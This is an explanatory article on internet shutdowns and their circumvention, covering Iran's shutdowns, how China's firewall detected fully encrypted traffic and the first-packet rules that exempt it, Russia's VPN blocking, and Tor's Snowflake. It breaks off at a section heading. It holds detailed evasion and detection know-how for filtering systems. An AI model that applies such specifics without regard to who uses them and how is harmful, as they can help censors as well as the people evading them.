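# Circumvention of internet shutdowns through VPNs, satellite links and mesh networks

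## How internet access is cut, and what each method leaves open

An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut of internet access for everyone in a country or area. Governments order most shutdowns, often during protests, elections or wars. A block is narrower and makes one service or site unreachable while the rest of the internet keeps working. Getting around either is called circumvention. People do it by sending their traffic through a server in another country with a virtual private network (VPN), connecting by satellite, or using messaging apps that pass data from phone to phone without the internet. Circumvention limits what any halt order can achieve. A halt order is an official order to make a network or online service, such as a messaging app, a news site or an AI model, unavailable.

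Schneier (2025), in *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, dates the first notable case to Egypt in 2011. The practice has since spread widely. The digital rights organisation Access Now counts shutdowns each year with a coalition of civil society groups, and its report *When repression meets resistance* (2026) recorded 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar accounted for 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India for 65. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, and 75 shutdowns were still in effect at the start of 2026.

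Access Now's total combines cuts to internet access with blocks of communication services. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), a technical guide published by Access Now, counts a block of WhatsApp or Facebook as a shutdown because people use those services to talk to one another, but classes a block of Wikipedia or a newspaper as censorship. Many events in the count may therefore be blocks by the definition above. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* is stricter and includes only events that remove internet access for a significant group of people. Access Now's count is also a minimum. Schneier gave 296 for 2024, which Access Now later raised to 304, and Access Now's launch announcement of 31 March, *Rising and resisting in the darkness* (2026), gives the 2025 total as "at least 313". That total includes only 20 shutdowns by the Russian authorities,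 although early information points to hundreds or even thousands of disruptions across Russia's regions that year.

### From the phone to the foreign server

When someone opens a foreign news site on a phone, the phone connects by radio to a mobile mast, which links it to the network of the mobile operator, the user's internet provider. The phone has only the site's name, so it queries a Domain Name System (DNS) server, usually one that the provider runs, to get the numerical address of the machine that hosts the site. It then sends its request to that address.

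To leave the country, a request has to cross an international gateway. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes Iran's two main gateways as the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, which carries most of the traffic, and a research institute that mainly serves universities. At each junction, a router picks the next hop from a routing table. Networks keep these tables current by using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can deliver to. When the request arrives, the company behind the site can estimate the user's country from the sender's address and refuse to serve the request, which is called a geoblock.

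An order to cut access can take effect at internet providers, international gateways, companies that run services, or users' phones. Hall, Aaron and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, note that a government can easily list its internet providers, usually has clear jurisdiction over them, and can use them to monitor every customer's domestic and foreign traffic. A gateway is the best place to control traffic crossing the border, but it can't control traffic between two users inside the country. Companies that run services respond to legal pressure and fear of liability. Compulsory software on phones is hard to deploy at scale and easy for users to get around.

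### What still works after each method

The crudest way to cut access is to shut off the physical infrastructure. During elections in Malaysian Borneo in 2013, people who contacted Access Now's helpline reported that the authorities had powered off the masts around key polling stations. A milder method switches off only mobile data, leaving voice calls, landlines and fixed broadband working. Björksten points out that this may be all a government needs if most people reach social media from their phones. People who have broadband at home, or a neighbour who does, can still get online. If the power or cables are also down, people are left with satellite, radio and battery-powered equipment, most of which they must have bought and set up beforehand.

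Throttling slows connections until pages and videos fail to load, but text needs so little capacity that it often still gets through. In June 2025, people in Iran could often connect to a circumvention tool but do little with it beyond basic text messaging, according to *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), a study by the human rights organisation Miaan Group with network researchers and the digital rights group ASL19.

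A government can block a site by falsifying DNS answers, so that a lookup returns the wrong address or none. The site's server and the route to it are unaffected, so a user who gets the right address from a DNS server outside the government's reach can still connect. Björksten rates the cost of this workaround as low. China uses a version that is harder to circumvent, in which equipment inside the network detects lookups on their way to any DNS server and tries to deliver a forged answer before the genuine one arrives. The equipment does not distinguish Chinese users' lookups from foreign ones passing through Chinese networks, so people in other countries also receive forged answers.

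Filtering equipment compares each connection with a list of forbidden addresses or names. Deep packet inspection also examines the traffic itself. Encryption hides the contents of a page, but Hall and colleagues explain that the opening message of an encrypted connection often carries the site's name in readable form, because many sites can share one address and the server has to select the right security certificate. Iran's equipment reads that name and, if the site is on the list, injects a forged signal that resets the connection. Connections to anything not on the list still go through, so tools that conceal the true destination, such as VPNs, can get past the filter. The filter can detect only an encrypted connection to the VPN's server. Feldstein, in a Carnegie Endowment paper on shutdowns, finds VPNs most useful when a government blocks particular sites but preserves overall connectivity.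 Censors have responded by learning to recognise VPN traffic.

In a route withdrawal, the country's networks stop announcing their addresses through BGP, so routers elsewhere delete the entries and can no longer deliver traffic from abroad. A VPN cannot help, because no path leads to its server or back. Domestic traffic can continue, and so can any link that bypasses the national network, such as a satellite dish. Björksten notes that routing changes take time to spread and to undo, and tend to cause problems beyond the border. A government can avoid some of these drawbacks by having the networks keep announcing their addresses while routers at the gateway silently discard the packets. The two methods look the same to users, but an outside observer who knows what to check can distinguish them.

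An allowlist blocks everything except what is on it, whereas a filter blocks only listed items. The entries may be services, types of traffic or individual users, and Iran's 2026 shutdowns allowed both approved services and approved users. Circumvention tools then have to send their data inside approved traffic or make it look like approved traffic.

A geoblock depends only on where the user appears to be and doesn't affect the user's own network, so a VPN server in a permitted country can get around it. If the company instead shuts down the service on its own servers, nobody can reach it from anywhere, and the workarounds for a cut network don't help.

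### Collateral damage

Methods that leave less open also cause more collateral damage, meaning the lawful or valuable traffic that a block stops along with its target. The damage can come from a careless rule, as when a filter meant for one address blocks a whole popular domain, or from the breadth of the cut. During Iran's shutdown of November 2019, the chief executive of the website Takhfifan told a newspaper that the site had lost 80% of its sales and would have to close if the connection did not return, according to the Internet Society's *Iran (Islamic Republic of)*.

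Makers of circumvention tools place forbidden material or relay servers inside the big cloud platforms that the country's own businesses and ministries use, so that a government can't block the tools without also disrupting those users. Miaan Group's study calls this strategy "collateral freedom". The same protection can arise by accident. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that five of the fifteen address blocks belonging to an Iranian video company stayed reachable in that year's shutdown. Those five ran over a British content delivery network, which stores copies of sites close to their users, and the gateway could not discard the traffic without disrupting the network's other customers.

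Iran has worked for more than a decade to make shutdowns less damaging to itself. Its National Information Network hosts banking, government services and shopping on machines inside the country, so these can keep running when foreign access stops. The more daily life runs on the domestic network, the less protection shared platforms give, and the longer a government can keep foreign access cut off.

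### How outsiders detect a cut

Governments seldom publish the technical details of a shutdown, so most public knowledge comes from remote measurement. The Internet Outage Detection and Analysis project (IODA), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, combines three signals, as its *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* explains. It compares routing announcements every five minutes. It sends small test messages to about 4.2 million blocks of addresses at least once every ten minutes and records which ones reply. It also monitors a "telescope", a range of addresses that receives only stray background traffic from connected devices. When that traffic stops coming from a country, its devices have probably lost their connection.

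Companies with large networks can detect a shutdown from their own traffic. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites and runs a public DNS service, saw Iranian connectivity plummet on 8 January 2026 (*What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*, 2026). The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) relies on volunteers inside the affected country, who run its app on their phones and computers to test particular sites and services. These tests let OONI distinguish a block of WhatsApp from a general failure, but volunteers can't send in results without a connection.

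Each of these measurement methods has limits. Routing data do not show a cut in which the gateway discards packets but leaves the route announcements in place. IODA cannot observe Iran's domestic network, because running measurements there could put people in serious danger. Counts of visible machines can be too high. After each of the 2026 shutdowns, one such count rose to about 3.6 times its normal level, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the rise to gateway equipment that was forging replies from addresses with no machine behind them. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) includes data from June 2025 because the cut happened to come during a routine study of Iranian censorship.

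The signals record announcements, replies and traffic volumes, not the number of people online. A 90% fall in traffic therefore does not mean that 90% of users have gone offline. Someone who used to watch videos and can now send only text is still connected but generates almost no traffic.

### Iran in 2019, 2022 and 2025

In November 2019, the Iranian government raised fuel prices by as much as 300% and protests spread. On 16 November, operators began cutting the international connection of a country whose population ARTICLE 19's *Iran* (2020) puts at over 80 million. The three large mobile operators disconnected first, at about 5:30 p.m. OONI's *Iran's nation-wide Internet blackout* (2019) reports that almost all other providers followed within five hours, whereas Miaan Group's study says that nationwide isolation took more than a day. OONI's timing is probably the better guide to when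 most people lost access, because OONI worked from signals for individual networks as the event unfolded. A few late networks could explain the longer figure. The staggered start suggests that each company carried out the order separately.

Iran's 2019 shutdown worked mainly by route withdrawal, as IODA and Miaan Group both describe it, but some operators kept their routes and dropped the traffic instead. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka calculate that the share of Iran's address blocks visible in global routing fell from 85.1% to 54.7% at its lowest, so more than half were still visible while traffic was down to around 5% of normal. OONI's data show that one large state network's route announcements did not drop that day, although its machines stopped answering.

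Most Iranians could use only the domestic network. Miaan Group's study describes VPNs as useless in this period because no foreign traffic could pass, but there were gaps. OONI heard that some hosting companies, banks, businesses and journalists kept their access. Its app ran on 21 Iranian networks between 16 and 23 November, though those dates include the first days of recovery. DNS lookups also still crossed the border from some networks, and OONI's researchers thought these could in theory carry small amounts of other data.

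The shutdown of autumn 2022 was much narrower. Mahsa Amini, a young woman, had died in police custody, and the protests that followed were largest in the evenings. From 21 September to 3 October the authorities repeatedly cut mobile data from about four in the afternoon until midnight, then restored it overnight. IODA's estimate of the total is around 100 hours. Fixed lines generally stayed up, with heavier filtering, and traffic on some of them rose as people switched from their phones. The authorities also blocked Instagram, WhatsApp and app stores. These measures disrupted live reporting and street coordination while sparing offices and banks, but people with a fixed line and a working VPN could generally still reach blocked services. The curfews appeared in IODA's routing signal, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, who used occasional snapshots, found the overall share of visible address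 blocks almost unchanged. The two findings are consistent if the nightly dips were small and brief.

By June 2025 Iran had changed its method again, and the routes stayed up during the shutdown. Israel began air strikes on Iran on 13 June, and the communications ministry announced temporary restrictions the same day. The near-total cut, for which the government cited cyberattacks, ran from 18 June to the early hours of 21 June, and traffic was back at expected levels on 25 June. Equipment at the national border gave false DNS answers, let through only name lookups and ordinary web traffic, and used deep packet inspection to reset connections to forbidden sites. International traffic fell by about 90%.

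Cui, in *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear*, tested a random sample of services hosted in Iran from outside the country during the shutdown. Name lookup, clock synchronisation and VPN-type connections failed early, and web, email and file transfer failed later. Because Cui measured what could be reached from abroad, the results are better evidence of how the filter spread than of what Iranians could open. Some networks lost service earlier than others and some came back later, which complicates Miaan Group's account of one central switch that acted on all providers at once.

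Psiphon, a free circumvention tool that switches between several kinds of connection, still served 1.5 million users at the height of the shutdown, about a third of its normal number. Psiphon contributed to the study that reports this figure, and makers of such tools have an interest in reporting success, but only they can count their users. The study concludes that more Iranians got online than in 2019. The tools could still connect because the shutdown left an opening for web traffic.

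### Three tests of a halt order

An order to halt use of a network or service can be judged by whether it ends most use, use by organised and determined groups, or all use. Whether the June 2025 order worked depends on which of these standards is applied.

The June order very probably ended most internet use. Traffic doesn't correspond exactly to the number of people online, but a 90% fall is still hard to reconcile with normal use. Some use continued, since 1.5 million people were on a single tool. That is consistent with the fall in traffic, because they made up less than 2% of a population of more than 80 million. Use by determined groups is harder to judge, because we can't tell from a count of users who they were or what they were doing.

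The same order can have such different results because people differ in how much trouble they will take to stay online. Most use of any service is casual, and a fairly small obstacle, such as a page that fails to load twice, ends it. People with a strong reason to stay connected will pay for workarounds, learn to use them and prepare before the cut. The workarounds that survive the harshest methods require money and advance planning, which an organised group can manage far more easily than a household. A group also needs fewer connections, since one member who is online can relay for the others. During the five-day blackout around Tanzania's election in October 2025, Tanzanians who had filmed killings could not immediately share the recordings widely but still got them out to the world in small batches, according to the activist Maria Sarungi, quoted by Access Now.

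Collateral damage also discourages a complete cut. A government keeps some connections open because banks, hospitals and its own offices need them, and those connections may also carry other traffic. Iran nevertheless cut even its domestic network in January 2026, and began restoring it about ten days later.

How much a leak in a shutdown matters depends on the government's purpose. A government that wants to disrupt a march may be satisfied with cutting off most phones for six hours, but one that wants to hide a massacre has failed if a single video reaches a foreign newsroom. If a government fears what a few capable people could do with a service, a fall in total use is almost no evidence of success, because those people are the most likely to have prepared for the shutdown.

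## How VPNs pass a block, and how censors detect them

A VPN hides a connection's destination from the network that carries it. Aceto and colleagues note that VPNs are among the most widely used ways to get around a block.

### Inside a VPN connection

A VPN app holds the address of at least one server abroad, or fetches one when it starts. When the user switches it on, the app connects to that server and the two exchange a few messages, called a handshake, to agree on encryption keys. After that, the phone passes its traffic to the app instead of sending it straight out. If the user opens a blocked news site, the app encrypts the whole packet meant for the site, including the site's address, and puts it inside a new packet addressed to the VPN server. DNS lookups normally travel the same way, so the internet provider can't falsify the answers.

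The internet provider can read only the outer packet, which gives it the user's address, the server's address, a port number (which identifies the program that should handle the packet on the receiving machine), the packet's size and the time. The server abroad removes the outer layer, decrypts the contents and sends the request to the news site from its own address. The site replies to the server, which encrypts the reply and returns it to the phone. The site receives only the server's address, so the visitor appears to be in the server's country, which is why a VPN can also get round a geoblock. The VPN operator can now see which sites its customers visit, as the provider could before.

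The provider can still see that a customer has an encrypted connection to a machine abroad. This is weak evidence of circumvention, because banking apps, video calls and nearly all websites use encrypted connections too, and many companies run VPNs for their staff. To block only circumvention, a censor has to distinguish it from these other uses.

### Finding the server

Censors can detect a VPN by its server's address. They keep lists of known VPN servers and drop any connection to them, according to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025). A commercial VPN can hardly keep its addresses secret, since it has to give them to its customers and a censor can sign up as one. The operator can move to new addresses, but the censor can then look for those.

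A censor can also recognise the protocol, the set of rules the app and the server use to exchange data. Two common VPN protocols, OpenVPN and WireGuard, produce messages with characteristic patterns, or fingerprints. Deep packet inspection can match these fingerprints without a list of addresses, even though it cannot read the messages' contents. The survey cites research in which even VPN services sold as "obfuscated" were recognisable.

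The third method is active probing, in which a machine controlled by the censor connects to a suspected server, sends it test messages and observes the response. An OpenVPN server, for example, handles messages with an invalid length in an unusual way, and the time it takes to close the connection can reveal what it is. China has used probes since at least 2011. In 2012 its national filtering system, known as the Great Firewall, detected possible connections to the anonymity network Tor by an unusual list of encryption options in the handshake, then probed the servers to confirm that they were running Tor. Pattern matching takes little enough computing power to apply to a great deal of traffic, but it makes mistakes, so censors can use probing, which is slower and much more accurate, to check the results.

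### Hiding the address and disguising the traffic

Tor sends each connection through several volunteer-run relays, with a layer of encryption for each, so that no single relay can identify both the user and the site they are visiting. The Tor software needs a public list of relays, and a censor can download it and block every address listed. Tor therefore keeps some relays, called bridges, off the list and gives out their addresses a few at a time. A patient censor can still collect these addresses by posing as many users, or find them by probing.

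Snowflake, a system that Tor users can switch on, replaces the small stock of secret addresses with a large and constantly changing one. *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault et al., 2024) describes its design. Volunteers in uncensored countries act as proxies, or go-betweens, by installing a browser extension or keeping a web page open. A user's software first asks a central server, the broker, for a volunteer. It can't contact the broker directly, because a censor would block that address, so it sends the request through a large web service that the censor is reluctant to block. In one version, the request appears to outside observers to be going to a popular site on a content delivery network, while the encrypted part contains the broker's real name. Sending all of a user's traffic this way would be too expensive, but the request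 is only about 1,500 bytes long.

Snowflake's broker pairs the user with a volunteer, and their computers connect using WebRTC, the technology browsers use for video calls. The volunteer's browser passes the encrypted traffic to a bridge, which feeds it into Tor. When the volunteer closes the page, the user's software finds another volunteer and continues where it left off. The design doesn't depend on users knowing a secret that censors don't, so a censor gains little by downloading and studying the software. In March 2024, Snowflake had an estimated 35,000 users connected at any one time.

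Psiphon, the tool that many Iranians used during the June 2025 shutdown, tries several kinds of connection, including VPN tunnels, web proxies and SSH, a protocol that administrators use to control remote computers. If a censor blocks one kind, the app switches to another. Psiphon's operators also run their own network of servers, and Aceto and colleagues point out that this central management lets Psiphon adapt quickly when censorship changes.

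All these tools also have to disguise their traffic, which developers do in two ways. One is to make it look like something the censor allows, usually TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. An imperfect copy is easy to spot, as the Tor handshake was in China in 2012, so it is safer to send the data through a genuine TLS connection. Even then, small details of the handshake have to match those of popular software. The other way is to encrypt every byte, so that the traffic looks random and has no fixed pattern to match. Shadowsocks and VMess, two protocols popular in China, do this, as does obfs4, which many Tor bridges use. But ordinary TLS connections open with a partly readable handshake, so traffic that looks random from the first byte is unusual, and a filter can look for it.

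### How China's firewall picked out random-looking traffic

From May 2019, China's firewall used the length and randomness of a connection's first packet to pick out possible Shadowsocks servers, and then probed them. Developers changed their software so that probes would reveal nothing useful, and from September 2020 the redesigned servers stayed unblocked. On 6 November 2021, two days before a plenary session of the Communist Party's central committee, people in China reported that Shadowsocks and VMess servers had stopped working. The firewall had begun blocking them in real time, and in more than 99% of later tests it did so without probing them first.

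In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out the firewall's method by sending specially made messages from rented servers in Beijing to servers in San Francisco and recording what left one end and what arrived at the other. When the firewall detected a message, it dropped everything the same client sent to the same port of the same server, usually for two or three minutes, so a run of failed connections showed that it had reacted. It did not react every time, so the researchers repeated a message up to 25 times before concluding that it did not trigger blocking.

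One test used messages made of a single byte repeated 100 times, and covered all 256 possible bytes. Forty of them led to a block. A byte consists of eight bits, each a one or a zero, and all forty had exactly four ones. There are 70 such bytes, and the 30 that got through were all printable characters, such as letters and digits. From many tests of this kind, the researchers concluded that the firewall has no definition of encrypted circumvention traffic. It exempts whatever resembles something else and may block the rest. A connection gets through if its first data packet meets any one of these conditions:

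- The average number of ones per byte is 3.4 or less, or 4.6 or more. Random data averages four.
- The first six bytes are printable characters.
- More than half of all the bytes are printable characters.
- More than 20 printable characters appear in a row.
- The opening bytes match TLS or HTTP, the protocol for unencrypted web pages.

These checks take very little computing power. The firewall applied them only to the first data packet of each connection, and only to connections using TCP, the method of sending data that most websites use. It did not check UDP, a lighter method common in video calls and VPNs.

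The firewall also targeted only some destinations. Wu and colleagues scanned a tenth of the internet's older-style (IPv4) addresses and obtained clear results for 5.5 million, of which about 98% were unaffected. Most of the affected addresses belonged to companies that rent servers cheaply to individuals, where people tend to set up proxies. The firewall largely spared Akamai and Cloudflare, two big content delivery networks. Even at the affected addresses, it blocked only 26.3% of the suspicious connections, apparently at random. That is still enough to ruin a proxy, because loading one web page can take ten connections, and the chance that all ten get through is about 5% (0.737 to the tenth power).

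The researchers estimated how much ordinary traffic the rules would block by applying them to copies of 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules would have blocked about 0.6%, or 9.7 million connections. Nearly all of these were probably mistakes, since few people on an American campus need to get past a censor, and many of the connections began with the same few bytes, which random data would not do. The researchers then sent 442,928 different sets of opening bytes from these connections past the real firewall. It let through only one that their rules had marked for blocking, so the inferred rules were very close to the real ones. The 0.6% figure is less certain for China, where people use different apps.

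In January 2022, the researchers told the developers of the main tools what they had found, and within a day or two several of them changed their software so that its first packet would meet one of the exemptions. The changes still worked in China in February 2023. One service reported that it had been completely blocked in Iran and that the same kind of change had brought it to 850,000 daily users there.

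According to a later presentation by Wu and colleagues, the live blocking of random-looking traffic stopped on 15 March 2023, two days after the end of the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president. By then the main tools had been evading the filter for a year, so it may no longer have been worth running. The timing also fits a pattern since 2019 of heavier blocking around political meetings and anniversaries. On 5 October 2022, shortly before a party congress, the firewall had begun to block tools that use TLS, so making traffic look like an ordinary website was no longer a safe alternative to making it look random.

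### Small errors across a whole country's traffic

Wu and colleagues think the firewall's narrow targeting may be a response to the base-rate problem, which is that even an accurate test for something rare can produce mostly false positives. Suppose people in a country make a billion connections abroad each day, and a million of them come from circumvention tools. A filter that blocks all of those but also wrongly blocks 0.6% of the rest will stop about six million ordinary connections, so about six out of every seven blocks will be mistakes.

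The table shows what happens if the censor applies the filter to a random 26.3% of connections, as China did, or only to the addresses of companies that rent out servers. These addresses are assumed to receive 90% of the circumvention traffic and 2% of all other traffic.

| Where the filter applies | Circumvention connections blocked | Ordinary connections blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
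|---|---|---|---|
| All connections | 1,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 14% |
| A random 26.3% | 263,000 | 1,580,000 | 14% |
| Server-rental addresses only | 900,000 | 120,000 | 88% |
| A random 26.3% of connections to server-rental addresses | 237,000 | 32,000 | 88% |

Random sampling reduces mistaken blocks and correct blocks in the same proportion. Concentrating on suspicious addresses improves accuracy far more. Still, sampling misses less proxy traffic than the table suggests, because someone using a proxy keeps returning to the same server, and after one detection the firewall blocks the repeat visits too.

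The example also shows why developers want their tools' traffic to resemble popular traffic. If a disguise raises the filter's error rate from 0.6% to 3%, the number of ordinary connections blocked rises fivefold, to 30 million a day. The censor must then accept the damage, limit the filter to fewer addresses or find a better test.

### Iran's filters, measured from abroad

Wu and colleagues could rent servers in China, but sanctions and strict regulation make that very difficult in Iran, and volunteers who run tests there take a risk. Tai, Sengottuvelavan and colleagues (2025), in *IRBlock*, mapped Iran's filters from outside the country, without local servers or volunteers. This was possible because the filters react to traffic entering Iran as well as traffic leaving it. If a machine in North America sends an Iranian address a lookup for a banned site, the filter returns a forged answer,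 even if no computer uses that address. After the first scans, the researchers avoided addresses known to belong to working machines.

From November 2024 to mid-January 2025, researchers tested all of Iran's roughly 11 million IPv4 addresses every day. About 6.8 million were subject to forged DNS answers and to block pages on unencrypted websites. The researchers then tested more than 500 million registered domains and found 3.3 million blocked. Over half of these, 1.7 million, were blocked only because of how their names ended. One rule covers every domain ending in .il, the country code of Israel, and others cover .com.mx, used by Mexican businesses, and .my.id, used in Indonesia. Blocking by ending means Iran doesn't have to judge each site individually, and most of the affected sites have probably never published anything the government objects to.

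The finding most relevant to VPNs is that a filter began dropping all UDP traffic on test connections to about 5.4 million Iranian addresses. The researchers sent each address a UDP packet that imitated QUIC, a newer protocol that browsers use to load web pages, then sent a lookup for a banned site using the same ports. The lookup would normally bring back a forged answer, so a missing answer meant that the filter had begun dropping the traffic. QUIC encrypts the opening message that contains the site's name, and dropping the traffic takes less computing than reading that message. OpenVPN and WireGuard also often run over UDP, but because the test packets imitated QUIC, the result is direct evidence of a filter on QUIC and only indirect evidence about VPNs.

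Enforcement varied widely between networks. Filters forged DNS answers for more than 98% of addresses at the Telecommunication Company of Iran, the largest network, but only about 1% at the mobile operators MCCI and IranCell. Tai and colleagues suggest that some networks may have exemptions, and the address that hosts the president's website did escape filtering. But the big mobile operators seem unlikely to be exempt, because Iran has often restricted mobile users in particular. Their filters may instead not respond to tests from abroad.

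During the June 2025 shutdown, Iran's border equipment let through only name lookups and ordinary web traffic. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) reports tests in which common VPN protocols failed without a reply. With an allowlist like this, a censor can stop a VPN without recognising it.

### Russia's filtering boxes

In 2018, Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, tried to block the messaging app Telegram. Telegram kept switching to new IP addresses at big hosting companies, and Roskomnadzor blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon, Hetzner and others before it gave up, according to Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026). A 2019 law required every internet provider to install deep packet inspection boxes, known by the Russian initials TSPU. Roskomnadzor controls the boxes directly, and the providers have no say in what they block. Mass installation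 began in 2020, according to the analysis site Re: Russia.

The boxes let Roskomnadzor impose a new rule across the country quickly. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Roskomnadzor blocked all QUIC connections to other countries. *On Russia's Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship* (Heitmann, Niere and colleagues, 2026) examines this block. Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool, says in its summary of the paper that QUIC traffic from Russia to Cloudflare fell by 46% within days. At some point between May 2022 and July 2023, Roskomnadzor replaced the block with a rule that blocks QUIC connections only to particular sites.

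By the summer of 2025, technically skilled Russians kept several VPNs installed, and on a given day none of them might work, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025). Roskomnadzor said in February 2026 that it had blocked 469 VPN services, and Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that the authorities had been blocking the three most popular VPN protocols since December. Mediazona's account of VLESS, one of the most advanced of the targeted protocols, suggests that the blocking was only partly effective, because most VPN companies sent their customers new settings and kept operating. The filtering equipment also has limited capacity, and a telecoms source told the newspaper *Kommersant* that blocked sites occasionally become reachable when it can't keep up with the traffic.

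In tests from November 2025 to 29 March 2026, nearly every Snowflake connection from Russia succeeded. On 30 March, nearly every connection through a standard proxy failed, according to user reports that Lantern summarises. Snowflake's designers had expected censors to block the proxies' addresses, but Roskomnadzor had not done so. Recordings of the traffic showed that all the failed connections had the same fingerprint in their WebRTC handshake, while one with a different fingerprint went through at full speed.

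Such a filter does very little collateral damage if hardly any other software produces the same handshake. The weakness was in the standalone program that some volunteers run instead of the browser extension. On 16 April the Tor Project (2026) told them that an update would vary the handshake and imitate other software. Volunteers who used a browser did not need to do anything, because the filter had not blocked them. Their handshakes presumably looked like those of real video calls, so Russia could not have blocked them without disrupting those calls too.

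Roskomnadzor appears to have turned to much blunter methods in the autumn. Ten VPN services reported tighter blocking in the week after September's parliamentary elections, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). *Why VPNs in Russia now go down by whole hosting subnets* (2026), published by a VPN review site, reports that since August the authorities have been blocking hosting companies' addresses in ranges of 256 or more. An operator can't escape such a block by moving a server to a neighbouring address, and every other customer in the range goes offline too. The claim rests largely on an anonymous Telegram channel, but a check of 435 points in November gives it some indirect support. The check found signs that connections to foreign hosting companies were stalling after the first 16 kilobytes, whatever they were carrying, according to Antipov's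 *Первые 16 КБ ваши. Дальше российский интернет перестаёт отвечать за зарубежные серверы* (2026). That is enough data for a handshake but too little for most web pages.

The newest evidence on how fast censors block VPN servers comes from the people who run them. *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки* (Antipov, 2026) describes an analysis of about 1.3 million of their chat messages over 15 months. One administrator in the analysis lost 19 addresses in one minute on 5 November. Another lost four servers in turn, the first after more than a year, the next two after about 40 days each and the last after only four days. By 14 November, some administrators said that new addresses became unreachable from two Moscow-based networks, MTS and MGTS, within a minute or two.

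These are complaints from one professional community, and the analyst made no network measurements. Complaints were most concentrated on 15 August, apparently because of a cooling failure at a foreign data centre. In late November, separate tests by a project called Red Atlas found connections to foreign servers breaking off in one part of MTS's mobile network, including connections to some servers that Akamai runs for Apple and Microsoft. Another part of MTS's network and a rival operator, MegaFon, had no such problem. Blocking has very probably become faster and broader on some networks, but nobody has shown this for the whole country. Roskomnadzor had just finished developing a traffic filter based on machine learning, which cost 2.27 billion roubles, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the change.

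### What decides the contest

Bocovich and colleagues describe circumvention as forcing censors to choose between blocking too much and blocking too little. The choice gets harder as disguises improve and easier as detectors do. Both keep improving, and most advances stay effective for months or a few years. When detection fails, a censor can still block a broader category of traffic known to include its target. How much it blocks depends on how much collateral damage the government will accept.

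China, which has a lot of foreign business to protect, confined its filter to about 2% of the addresses tested and spared the big content delivery networks. Russia backed down in 2018 when its attempts to block Telegram disrupted the customers of cloud companies. In 2026 Russia seems willing to make whole ranges of hosting addresses unusable, and the latest tests suggest that some Apple and Microsoft traffic has also been affected. Better equipment explains part of the change, and Russia is still buying more. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) reports that the budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles for filtering. But better detection ought to reduce the number of bystanders affected, and the autumn's blocks appear to have increased it, so the government's tolerance for damage must have risen too.

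Russia's digital ministry is considering a measure that would not require detecting VPNs, a cap on the foreign data each person can use, according to Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs*. All traffic through a VPN server abroad counts as foreign, even a visit to a Russian site, so VPN users would reach the cap first. People without a VPN could also reach it, because many Russian web pages load fonts, images or videos from abroad. The ministry has not decided whether to go ahead, or what would happen to someone who reached the cap.

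A cap would leave every VPN working for anyone who rationed their use, and a few gigabytes is plenty for text messages and documents. It would mainly make VPNs a nuisance for people who want to watch videos. Mediazona suggests this may be enough for the authorities if circumvention becomes so inconvenient that most people give up.

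## What the VPN surges after blocking orders show

When a government blocks a popular app, VPN companies often report that sign-ups have risen by hundreds or thousands of percent. These figures, the best known on VPNs, seem to contradict Mediazona's suggestion that most people will give up if circumvention becomes inconvenient enough, but they are a weak guide to what people do after signing up. Researchers who measured actual use have found both widespread evasion and large falls in use of the blocked app, sometimes after the same block.

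### The reported surges

Many of the figures in news reports come from Proton VPN, which sells VPN subscriptions and offers a free version. In its review of 2025, Proton VPN reports spikes in sign-ups in 62 countries, where a spike is any sudden rise of more than 100% over the previous baseline. An article by Proton VPN (2026) describes ten of the 2025 spikes, and a running log by Proton VPN (2026) covers 2026. The table lists some of the largest and best-known spikes. Its last column shows how many people would have signed up if the baseline had been ten a day.

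| Country and date | What happened | Reported rise | Ten sign-ups would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 22 January 2026 | Access briefly returned during a near-total shutdown | 400,000% | 40,010 |
| Gabon, 18 February 2026 | The media regulator suspended social media during protests | 60,000% | 6,010 |
| Azerbaijan, 12 October 2026 | Instagram and TikTok became unreachable during protests over school dress rules | 43,000% | 4,310 |
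| Afghanistan, October 2025 | The Taliban restricted social media | 35,000% | 3,510 |
| Iran, 28 May 2026 | Access partly returned after nearly three months | 25,000% | 2,510 |
| Papua New Guinea, 25 March 2025 | The government blocked Facebook | 14,000% | 1,410 |
| Togo, 26 June 2025 | Protesters and security forces clashed in the capital | 12,000% | 1,210 |
| Nepal, from 4 September 2025 | The government blocked 26 social media platforms | 8,000% | 810 |
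| Iran, 26 June 2025 | Access returned after the June shutdown | 5,500% | 560 |
| Uganda, January 2026 | Access returned after an election shutdown | 3,000% | 310 |
| Tanzania, after the October 2025 election | Access returned after a five-day shutdown | 2,000% | 210 |
| United Kingdom, July 2025 | Age checks became compulsory on adult sites | 1,200% | 130 |

The latest entries in the log are smaller. After Iraq and Jordan blocked Telegram in November 2026, sign-ups rose by 1,200% and 450%.

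### What a percentage leaves out

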